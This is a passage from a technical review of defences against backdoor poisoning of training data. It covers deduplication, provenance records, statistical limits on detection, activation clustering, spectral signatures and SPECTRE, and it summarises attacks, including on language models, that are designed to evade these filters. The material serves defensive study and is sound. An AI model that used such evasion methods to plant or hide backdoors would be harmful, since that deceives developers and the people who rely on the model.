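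A developer can measure how often reviewers catch poisoned items under working conditions by adding known examples to the review queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and removing them before training. The measured rate applies only to the kinds of trigger the developer thought to add. Adding these examples may not make reviewers more accurate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies for missed rare targets. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and those bursts also increased false alarms.

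### Removing duplicates

Developers routinely use software to delete duplicate documents because repeated text makes training less efficient, and this can remove some poison without anyone recognising it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that first deletes exact copies, then looks for documents that are nearly the same.

Comparing every pair among 100 million documents would take about 5,000 trillion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids this by turning the short phrases in each document into a list of numbers. Let s be the number of distinct phrases two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. Each number in their lists then matches with probability s. *FineWeb2* (2025) arranges the numbers in 14 groups of eight and looks for pairs that match on a whole group. The chance of finding a pair is:

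1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The software has a 92% chance of matching two documents when their similarity, s, is 0.8, but only a 5% chance when s is 0.5. It then keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies. If an attacker posted the same page 250 times, only one copy would remain, probably far too few for a backdoor.

Removing duplicates can miss poisoned documents that differ from one another. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents started with different text and ended with different random tokens, so two of them would share little besides the trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated poisoned comments on web pages and found that removing duplicate documents had no effect on how many survived. The comments averaged 37.5 words and appeared on pages that otherwise differed. Rewriting the documents with a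 language model removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived.

Deleting duplicates can also hide a sign of poisoning, because a reviewer who sees one copy doesn't know there were 250. *FineWeb2* records how many documents were in each cluster of duplicates, which would let a reviewer start with the most heavily copied text.

### Using records of where data came from

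Provenance records list where each item came from and when someone collected it. They let a developer judge a source without reading everything in it, which is why *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends them for datasets too large to inspect by hand.

A list of web addresses is a weak record of a dataset because the content at an address can change. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, relies on such a list. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of it, or around 40,000 images, for about $60. A stronger record includes a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the original that no longer matches if the file changes. A hash can't reveal poison that was already in the file when the hash was calculated.

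Good records also show which parts of a page outsiders could write. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages, and estimated that a poisoned comment would reach the final training data on 0.13% of pages. The filters removed most pages with comments, but at nearly the same rate whether the comments were poisoned or ordinary, so they weren't detecting the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times.

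Such records can make sampling far more efficient. Suppose that 3.4% of the pages in a 100-million-page dataset had comments, and that all 250 poisoned pages were among them. A reviewer who sampled only pages with comments would need about 41,000 for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, compared with 1.2 million from the whole dataset. But if none of the poisoned pages had comments, the smaller sample would miss them all. Well-known sources are not necessarily safe either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

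### Choosing which items to read

A developer without good records can still use a program to rank items by how unusual they are and have people review the top of the list. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested a score of this kind on a poisoned set of captioned images. Removing the highest-scoring 1% stopped a patch backdoor, and removing 5% stopped backdoors that used several other kinds of trigger.

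Ranking also makes human flags more reliable. Suppose 80 of the 100 poisoned images in the earlier example were among the 500 that a score ranked most suspicious. Reviewers with the same detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 50 poisoned images and 52 clean ones, so about half their flags would be correct instead of one in twenty. They would find 12 fewer poisoned images than if they had checked all 10,000, but they would check only a twentieth as many images. An attacker who knew how the score was calculated could try to make poisoned images score low, so reviewers would still need to check a random sample of low-scoring images.

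## How statistically similar poisoned data can be to clean data

A score that ranks samples by how unusual they are can detect poisoned samples only if they differ from clean ones in a way the score measures. Statisticians model clean samples as draws from one probability distribution, P0, and poisoned samples as draws from another, Pb. Each distribution gives the probability of drawing a particular pair of input and label, such as one exact photograph labelled "cat".

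### Total variation distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

TV(P0, Pb) = ½ Σ |P0(z) − Pb(z)|

The sum runs over every possible sample z. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum, as in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on backdoors planted directly in a model's weights. Suppose that 2% of clean photographs and 30% of poisoned ones show sunglasses, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is then ½ (0.28 + 0.28) = 0.28.

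The distance is also the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate that any filter could achieve when judging samples one at a time. In the sunglasses example, the best filter flags every photograph of someone in sunglasses. It catches 30% of the poisoned photographs and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, a gap of 0.28.

The results of a real filter therefore give a lower limit on the distance. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector caught nearly every CIFAR-10 image with one type of faint noise and wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images, so the distance was at least about 0.98. Their much weaker pixel detector would on its own give a lower limit of only 0.55. Both detectors examined the same images, and frequencies can be turned back into pixels with practically no loss of information, so the true distance was the same for both, and the pixel detector gave a smaller limit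 because its test was worse.

Poisoned and clean data can be statistically far apart even when a filter fails to separate them. For warped images, the gap between people's detection and false-alarm rates was 0.44 in Nguyen and Tran's study, but only 0.05 among Liu and colleagues' reviewers who had clean examples. Those reviewers did poorly, but a better test could still separate the images.

### Looking alike and being statistically close

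Two images can look identical and still come from distributions that don't overlap at all. In the handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues used, one corner of the image was always dark. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel there from 0 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody could see the change, but a program that flagged every image with a nonzero value at that pixel would catch all the poisoned images and no clean ones. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is therefore 1, the maximum.

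Attackers have a reason to move their samples away from the clean data. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed triggers that make the same change to every input. They found that a trigger of a given size works best when it points in the direction where clean data become scarce fastest. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, as with the dark corner, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed in theory, because a model can learn a new label for an empty region without changing its answers on clean inputs. But the poisoned samples are then easier to find if a defender knows where to look, as with Qi and colleagues' rare sentence structure.

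*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) points out that samples can differ from clean data in endless ways, and experiments can cover only a few of them.

Poisoned data can be far from clean data even when the images are unaltered, because the labels can differ. Suppose an attacker picks images at random from a dataset with two classes and reverses their labels. The images alone have a distance of 0, so no filter that ignores labels can tell them from clean images better than chance. If clean labels are always right, the image-label pairs have a distance of 1. If annotators instead mislabel 6% of images at random, 6% of clean samples and 94% of the attacker's samples have wrong labels, so the distance falls to 0.88.

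How much a trigger changes an image is also a poor guide to how far it separates triggered samples from clean ones in the network's representations. Tajalli and colleagues ranked 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate by both measures. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.11.

One of the attacks, which reduces an image's range of colours, had a PSNR of 40.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.8 for a plain patch (a higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original). Yet at 5% poisoning, the two attacks scored almost the same on how clearly poisoned samples formed their own cluster inside the network (0.500 and 0.507). A network can't separate two groups of new inputs that are statistically identical, so any separation inside it must reflect a difference in the inputs.

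### What the best-informed detector can do

A defender with a whole dataset can add up small differences over many samples. Pichler and colleagues worked out how much this can help. In their set-up, a coin toss determines whether a training set of N samples is clean or poisoned. If it is clean, every sample comes from P0. If it is poisoned, each sample comes from Pb with probability r, the poisoning rate, and otherwise from P0. A detector then classifies the set as clean or poisoned. Its error is the average of how often it misses a poisoned set and how often it flags a clean one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

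They compared four kinds of detector, in order of how much information each has:

- A model-only detector has the trained model and some extra clean samples.
- A data detector has the training data and some extra clean samples.
- An attack-blind detector has the training data and the exact clean distribution, P0.
- A fully informed detector has the training data, P0 and the poisoned distribution, Pb.

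Each detector can do at least as well as the ones above it. For example, the attack-blind detector can draw any number of clean samples from P0. Any limit on its performance therefore also applies to the model-only and data detectors.

Even the fully informed detector has a minimum error:

error ≥ ½ − ½ TV(P0ᴺ, P1ᴺ) ≥ ½ − (rN/2) TV(P0, Pb)

P1 is the mixture (1 − r)P0 + rPb, and the superscript N marks the distribution of a dataset of N samples. The best test reaches the first limit by checking whether the dataset is more probable under P1 than under P0. The second limit holds because mixing in clean samples reduces the distance per sample to r × TV(P0, Pb), and the distance for N samples is at most N times that.

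Take a training set of 50,000 samples with a poisoning rate of 1%, and suppose the distance between P0 and Pb is 0.0001. The error is then at least:

½ − (0.01 × 50,000 / 2) × 0.0001 = 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475

Even with a complete statistical description of the attack, the detector can be right at most 52.5% of the time. The dataset contains about 500 poisoned samples, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of differing from what a clean draw would have produced. On average, only 0.05 samples per dataset differ.

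At a distance of 0.002, the guaranteed minimum error falls to zero, but the detector's actual error may still be high. If 0.2% of poisoned samples have a feature that clean samples never have, about 63% of poisoned training sets include at least one such sample, and the lowest possible error is about 0.18. If a common feature appears in 50.2% of poisoned samples and 50% of clean ones, the distance is the same but the lowest possible error is about 0.498.

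Poisoned data this close to the clean data would also make the attack ineffective. At a distance of 0.0001, the two training sets are so similar that training on the poisoned one can produce a working backdoor at most 5 percentage points more often than training on the clean one. A reliable attack must change the training data more than this.

A fully informed detector can exploit this by training a model on the data and trying the trigger. If the trigger worked on 95% of models trained on poisoned data and 1% of models trained on clean data, the detector's average error would be only 3%. In practice, detection is difficult because defenders don't know the attack.

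### Why no detector works against every attack

Pichler and colleagues then asked how well an attack-blind detector could do against every attack in a large class, where each attack's distance from the clean data is at least 1 − β for some small β. If β is 0.001, P0 and Pb are at least 0.999 apart, so a detector that knew both could tell single samples apart almost perfectly. But they proved that when the set of possible samples is infinite and β is above zero, no attack-blind detector can guarantee an error below 0.5 across the whole class.

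The proof uses a secret list of samples. Suppose there are ten billion possible samples and clean data are equally likely to be any of them. The attacker chooses ten million at random and draws all the poisoned samples from that list. Anyone with the list could flag every sample on it, which would catch all the poison and only 0.1% of the clean samples. To someone without the list, each poisoned sample looks like any other random draw.

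The only clue is that poisoned samples repeat more often, because they are drawn from a shortlist of the possible samples. Among 500 poisoned samples, the chance of at least one repeat is about 1.2%. A clean dataset of 50,000 samples would contain a repeat about 12% of the time, so the clue is nearly worthless. As the number of possible samples grows, the shortlist also grows and repeats become rarer. A detector's error, averaged over all possible shortlists, then approaches 0.5, so for any detector there is at least one shortlist against which it does almost no better than guessing.

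For a finite set of K possible samples, the number of training samples a detector needs to keep its error at or below α is at least roughly:

N ≈ √(βK × ln(1 / 2α))

Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum for several datasets, with β = 0.001 and a maximum error of 10%:

| Dataset | Minimum number of training samples |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10⁹⁴² |
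| Adult (census records) | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 |

The same argument applies to a detector that checks individual inputs to a deployed model. Pichler and colleagues conclude that trying to design a detector that works without any assumptions about the attack is "an exercise in futility".

### How much the theorem rules out

The numbers for image datasets are less alarming than they look, because the proof assumes that every possible grid of pixels is equally likely to appear as clean data. Nearly all of those grids would look like static, not like real photographs. But a shortlist of ordinary photographs would also be hard to detect, because there are vastly more possible photographs than any dataset could hold.

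More importantly, the formal definition doesn't require the backdoor to work. A random shortlist of ordinary photographs with correct labels has no common feature for a model to learn, so the undetectable attack in the proof might not produce a backdoor. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the same limit holds for attacks that work.

Pichler and colleagues give a small example of 150 points in two classes, with half the points poisoned. The detector adjusts each point for its label, measures its position along one line, and tests whether the measurements fit the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the line moves the poisoned points and reverses their labels so that the measurements still look clean. The test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it did not detect the attack, even though the poison moved the model's boundary between the classes.

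But the attack evades only one detector. With the settings in the example, the poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones in the direction perpendicular to the detector's line. A detector that measured in that direction would separate them almost perfectly. The theorem likewise shows that for every detector there is an attack that evades it, but a different detector may catch that attack.

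The result also doesn't apply to detectors that can safely assume something about the data or the attack. For example, if there are few possible samples, a detector can count how often each one appears and compare the counts with the clean distribution. With ten possible samples, a poisoning rate of 10% and β = 0.001, a second theorem guarantees an error below 10% once there are about 27,000 training samples. Pichler and colleagues also show that a data detector with enough clean samples can do nearly as well as a fully informed one if the possible attacks are limited enough for a program to learn to recognise data unlike the clean data.

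Labelled examples of the attack would also help a defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* considers triggers that follow a general rule, which a model learns from the labels of poisoned samples. If ordinary training can learn the rule, a defender with the same number of examples, each labelled as triggered or untriggered, can learn it the same way. However, a defender who doesn't yet know whether there is a backdoor is unlikely to have such examples.

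Pichler and colleagues are right to insist that researchers should test a detector against attackers who know how it works. They also complain that researchers evaluate nearly all published defences only on backdoored models and don't report a false-alarm rate for clean ones.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Triggers are hard to identify in image datasets because clean data also contain many rare features that could serve as triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature.

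Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the correct labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered dataset became more likely to classify other things as cats when those things wore hats. The altered images were at least somewhat realistic, so someone photographing cats in hats could have created much the same dataset without intending to plant a backdoor.

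Suppose that one in 1,000 clean cat photographs includes a hat and all the poisoned ones do. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is then at least 0.999, and a filter for cats in hats would catch every poisoned photograph while removing only one in 1,000 clean ones. But the defender would have to know to look for hats, and the dataset may also contain cats in baskets, cats on pianos and thousands of other unusual combinations. A filter that flagged them all would discard a lot of clean data.

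Some features work as triggers without any attack. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image could make an ImageNet model classify the image as "tennis ball", and cite earlier work where deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data, including language models.

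This supports the claim that a model's reaction to a feature doesn't prove that someone planted the feature, though it doesn't show that every planted trigger resembles a natural feature. A yellow square on a stop sign is much easier to attribute to tampering than a hat on a cat, because people know roughly how traffic signs normally look. That knowledge is an assumption about clean data, which is what Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs.

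They found four common assumptions in existing defences, each of which can fail:

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in a network's representations | An attacker who knows this can make them overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | The attacker can use something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones | Clean-label samples may help |
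| Clean data contain enough common features for a model to do well without rare ones | Many useful features appear in only a few samples |

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that finding poisoned samples and training a classifier that resists all possible triggers are nearly equivalent statistically, meaning that a solution to one largely provides a solution to the other. A defender who trains such a classifier instead of looking for poisoned samples therefore faces largely the same statistical problem.

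### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example of a feature changes a model's output on other samples that have it. Let g(k) be the average output on samples with the feature when the training set contains k other samples with it. The output here is a measure of how strongly the model favours the sample's given label. The strength is:

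s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training data may noticeably improve a model's performance on that breed, while adding one more photograph containing grass hardly matters. A trigger should be a strong feature, meaning that an added example can have a large effect. The model doesn't respond to the trigger without poisoned samples and responds reliably with enough of them, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

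To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 models in each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They estimated how much including each image in training changed the output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. They gave high scores to images that appeared repeatedly in these groups, removed the top-scoring 10%, and retrained.

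The experiments covered eight combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Before the defence, models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. Afterwards, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, so the defence had largely stopped every attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. At 1.5% poisoning, the defence removed 5,000 images, but only 750 images in the whole dataset were poisoned, so at least 85% of those removed were clean.

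Another defence, which assumes that poisoned samples don't improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight experiments and reduced clean accuracy less. But with 10% clean-label poison, the model's accuracy on triggered images was 71% with this defence and 85% with the strongest-feature method. The strongest-feature assumption therefore seems most useful against clean-label attacks, where the other defence's assumption is weakest.

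The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in one experiment, in which 5% of the images were poisoned. The researchers' estimates of the trigger's strength identified the poisoned images with an AUROC of only 0.609, where guessing would give 0.5. Each random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the model to learn the trigger fully. Adding another changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers instead trained each model on 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

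This failure shows that a successful trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned samples, but not necessarily at the number in the defender's training subsets. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by plotting the results for images they knew were poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do. A defender could try several subset sizes, but each would require training many more models.

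The method also removes the highest-scoring images whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature would be a natural one, and the defence would throw away clean samples that the model may need. All eight experiments used poisoned data, so they don't show how much damage this would do.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can often distinguish planted triggers from natural ones if they make a more specific assumption. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied models from TrojAI, a US government competition to find backdoored models. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. In a separate model trained on ImageNet, a small patch showing a junco's eyes and beak made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

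EX-RAY assumes that a natural trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish two classes, and that a planted trigger consists of other features. It finds a small set of internal units that account for the difference between two classes, such as hummingbirds and juncos, and then the units that account for the trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural.

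EX-RAY would accept a junco's beak as a natural trigger, but not a yellow square that makes a model label hummingbirds as juncos. Adding this check to an existing scanner removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms on clean models, but missed backdoors increased by up to 30%. An attacker can also build a trigger from the target class's own features, as Yin and colleagues did, and EX-RAY might mistake it for a natural one.

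## When a network's representations expose poisoned samples

Clean photographs differ from one another far more than a small trigger changes any of them, so a filter that looks for unusual pixels tends to miss the poisoned ones. A network trained on the same data can make them much easier to find. To classify a truck with a yellow patch as a bird, the network has to respond to the patch strongly enough to outweigh the truck's features. Real birds cause no such response, so the poisoned trucks and the real birds may end up far apart in the network's representations, even though both are labeled "bird".

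Researchers call this assumption latent separability. Filters based on it train a network on the suspect data, compare the representations of samples that have the same label, delete the outliers and retrain. The assumption depends on the trigger, so it failed for Dey and Islam's mislabelled dog images, which contained no trigger.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed one of the first filters of this kind. It has four steps:

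1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through it, record the activations (output values) of the last hidden layer, and group the samples by label.
3. Compress each sample's activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, a method that places two centres so that samples lie as close as possible to one of them.

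K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. In the most reliable test, the defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and then uses it to classify that cluster. If the new network classifies most of the excluded "speed limit" signs as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation but is less reliable. Clean classes often split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison usually splits 15 to 85. But one clean class of handwritten digits split 30 to 70, almost the same as a class of warning signs with 30% poison, which split 29 to 71.

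When 10% of each class of digits was poisoned, clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering the activations also sorted every sample correctly in a set of traffic signs and in a set of film reviews whose trigger was the made-up word "travelerthehorse".

Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class to see whether k-means would split the clean samples by digit and fail to separate the poisoned ones. Detection accuracy stayed close to 100%. They suggest that a network learns to tell classes apart, which doesn't require learning the differences within a class. The network therefore still represents a poisoned 6 labelled "7 or above" like a 6, while its representations of 7s and 8s are much the same.

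These were easy conditions for a filter, because poisoned samples made up 10% to 33% of the affected class. The researchers saw no obvious way for an attacker who controlled only the data to evade the method.

### Spectral signatures

A filter can also look for the direction in which representations vary most. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) treat each representation as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. For each label, the method subtracts the average representation h̄, finds the direction v along which the points are most spread out, and gives sample i the score:

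score(i) = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here hᵢ is the sample's representation, and the score is its squared distance from the average along v. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned samples the class could contain, deletes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring samples, and retrains.

The method works because poisoned samples that lie far from the clean ones increase the variance of the class. If a share e of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance d apart, the gap adds e(1 − e)d² to the variance along the line between them. When this is much larger than the natural variance, the direction of greatest variance points roughly from the clean samples to the poisoned ones.

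Let s² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if:

d² ≥ 6s²/e

A cut-off score then exists that misses less than a share e of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags less than a share e of the clean ones. The proof treats the two groups as complete distributions. For a finite dataset, the paper replaces the 6 with a 10 and also requires enough samples. Taking square roots gives the gap needed:

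| Poisoned share of the class | Gap needed, complete distributions | Gap needed, finite dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11s | 14s |
| 1% | 24s | 32s |
| 0.05% | 110s | 141s |

The share refers to one class, not the whole dataset. In CIFAR-10, 1% of a class is about 50 images, or 0.1% of the dataset. The last row corresponds to 250 poisoned samples in a class of 500,000. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a larger dataset makes the guarantee's condition harder to meet. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may still work when the gap is smaller.

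In Tran and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the trigger was a single pixel or a small shape, and the attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. In one of the harder cases, 250 images of planes labelled "bird" gave an attack success rate of 74.2%. The filter missed 57 of them, but after retraining the rate fell to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. In most of the other tests, the filter removed all or nearly all of the poison. The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisoned images.

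The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the filter deletes samples from all ten. To remove 250 poisoned images, it deletes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

### Poison outside the widest direction

With fewer poisoned samples, the direction in which the representations vary most may be unrelated to the trigger. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral signature filter cut attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 125, filtering raised attack success from 63% to 83%, because it deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in place.

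Suppose, for example, that the representations of clean birds have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because birds appear in many poses, and 1 in another. Poisoned samples make up 5% of the class and lie 5 units from the clean average in the narrow direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 2.2, but the variance in the wide direction is 100, so the filter scores samples along that direction, where the poisoned ones look ordinary.

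SPECTRE first whitens the representations, rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the clean variance becomes 1 in both directions, but the poison raises the total variance in the narrow direction to 2.2. The filter now picks that direction, in which the poisoned samples lie five standard deviations from the clean average.

The clean variance is hard to estimate because the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. Rescaling by the variance of the whole mixture would also turn the 2.2 into 1, and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean variance with robust statistics, which a small share of corrupted data can't change much. In the test with 125 poisoned images, the method found none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with the robust version.

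Robust estimates need a lot of data, and each class had only about 5,000 images for representations of 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE has to compress the representations first. It then cut the success rate of every single-pixel attack to 0.1% or less. It also removed every poisoned image in the clean-label tests, even when there were only 62. Spectral signatures found none of those 62, and clustering found at most five.

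Hayase and colleagues ran these tests on one dataset and gave the filter the number of poisoned images. Results elsewhere have been less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against an attack on small synthetic training sets. SPECTRE worked on some photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on the STL10 image dataset.

### When the clusters don't form

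*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provided an early counterexample, using poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers used spectral signatures to flag 135 images from a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of source and target classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, although a random selection of 135 would have included about 15. The poisoned images must have been closer to the average than most clean ones along the direction the filter used.

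Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption more systematically in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They ran six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 150 poisoned images that were either mislabelled or clean-label, then designed two new attacks to avoid separation. The table shows four of the existing attacks and both new ones.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by activation clustering | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
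|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Noise that differs for each image | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 1.6% |
| New blended attack | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| New patch attack | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

All six existing attacks left poisoned and clean images in separate clusters, and SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from each while deleting only 0.2% of the clean ones. It hardly worked against the new attacks. Activation clustering did poorly even against several of the existing attacks, at a poisoning rate far below those in its original tests.

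The new attacks discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone. It has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image, so it responds less strongly to the trigger. The poisoned samples also have less in common with one another, which makes the backdoor harder to learn. As Qi and colleagues strengthened the disguise of the blended attack, the share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to zero, but attack success without any defence also fell, from 89% to 57%.

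The disguise stopped working well when the researchers increased the poison to about 1,000 samples, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. Using less poison was not enough to hide an ordinary attack either. SPECTRE still removed 84% of the blended images when there were only 50. The researchers, who knew which samples were poisoned, also looked for the line that best divided them from the clean ones and still found a small difference.

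Some difference in the representations is unavoidable, but a filter may not make the comparison that reveals it. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies backdoors in models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. The last step of such a model compares weighted sums of the numbers in its final representation, so if a trigger changes the answer, it must also have changed that representation. This proves that a truck with the trigger differs from an ordinary truck. But the filters compare it with real birds, which must also produce the answer "bird", and the argument doesn't show that those representations differ.

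The same paper found that further training can hide a backdoor from a spectral test. The test's AUROC fell from 0.992 when the model had only partly learned the task to 0.587 once training had fully converged, because the direction of greatest spread then separated inputs by which of the two answers was correct instead of by whether they contained the trigger. A different probe of the same representations scored 0.985, so they still distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones.

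The filters can also fail without a clever attacker when classes differ in size. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested activation clustering on unevenly sized classes of handwritten digits. Its detection rate fell from 61.8% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest to 0.1% when the largest was 200 times the size. Clustering statistics become unreliable when a class has few samples, and real datasets of medical scans or road hazards are often this uneven.

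Detection can also fail when too much of a class is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test where half the images in one CIFAR-10 class were poisoned. Clustering flagged none of them, probably because it was set to treat only a small cluster as suspicious. Spectral scores had an AUROC of 0.545, close to guessing. This would be expected from the formula, because the average of two equal groups lies halfway between them, so both groups get similar scores.

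*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found existing filters ineffective for image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. The attack usually changes the labels of only part of a picture, which leaves no clear anomaly in the picture as a whole.

### Choosing which samples to poison

Most attackers in these experiments picked the images to poison at random. *Confidence-Driven Sampling for Backdoor Attacks* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that this makes the poison easier to detect. Most randomly chosen images are typical of their class, so a clean network places them near the class centre. Images that were closer to the centre of their own class before the attack lay farther from the target class afterwards. For example, a typical truck labelled "bird" stands out more than a blurry one that the clean network might have mistaken for a bird.

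Poisoned images are harder to tell apart from clean ones when they lie near the boundary between two classes, whatever the trigger. Dey and Islam's experiments included such images, of dogs that could pass as cats.

He and colleagues showed a tradeoff for the attacker in a simplified model, with two classes represented as discs of equal size and one point poisoned. A poisoned point near the boundary between the classes is less of an outlier in its new class, but it makes the backdoor weaker because the network relies less on the trigger, as it does with unaltered clean-label images. To find the boundary, the attacker must also know the training data and have a similar model.

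### Lasting effect against detectability

A backdoor has to escape detection and survive whatever the defender does to the model after training. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that these aims conflict. Adding a lot of poisoned data makes a backdoor hard to remove but easy to detect. With less, detection is harder, but routine repair can remove the backdoor. Researchers usually test detection and removal separately, so an attack can look dangerous in both sets of tests even if no single version of it does well in both.

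In add-on files for language models, a backdoor can become easier to detect as it gets stronger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tried 21 phrases on each file and measured how strongly the model reacted. With five poisoned samples, the backdoor did not work and the highest score was 0.02, the same as with none. The highest score rose to 0.53 with 20 samples and 1.00 with 25, when the backdoor was fully effective. The phrases included the real trigger, so the test measured the reaction to a known trigger, not the chance of finding an unknown one.

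The conflict is weaker for an attacker who controls the model's weights. Lukas and Kerschbaum built an attack for this setting that confines the backdoor to a small subset of the weights, and found it harder to remove and detect than data poisoning.

### What a small trusted dataset adds

A defender who can't identify the poisoned samples may still be able to repair the model. Lukas and Kerschbaum assume that the defender has a few images from a reliable source, but too few to train a good model from scratch. Their method trains the model further on these images while pushing its representations as far as possible from their original values. Maintaining accuracy on the trusted images preserves the model's useful behaviour but does not protect the backdoor.

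The repair worked against all six attacks tested, including Qi and colleagues' two new ones, and reduced clean accuracy by no more than 2%. It needed 500 images for CIFAR-10 (1% of the training data) and about 32,000 for ImageNet (2.5%). Checking 500 images by hand is easy, but 32,000 is a substantial job, and clean-label poison could pass the check.

Trusted samples can also set the threshold for a filter. Lin and colleagues train a network on the suspect data, add random noise to each sample and measure the change in the network's predictions:

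change(x) = average of max |p(x) − p(x + noise)|

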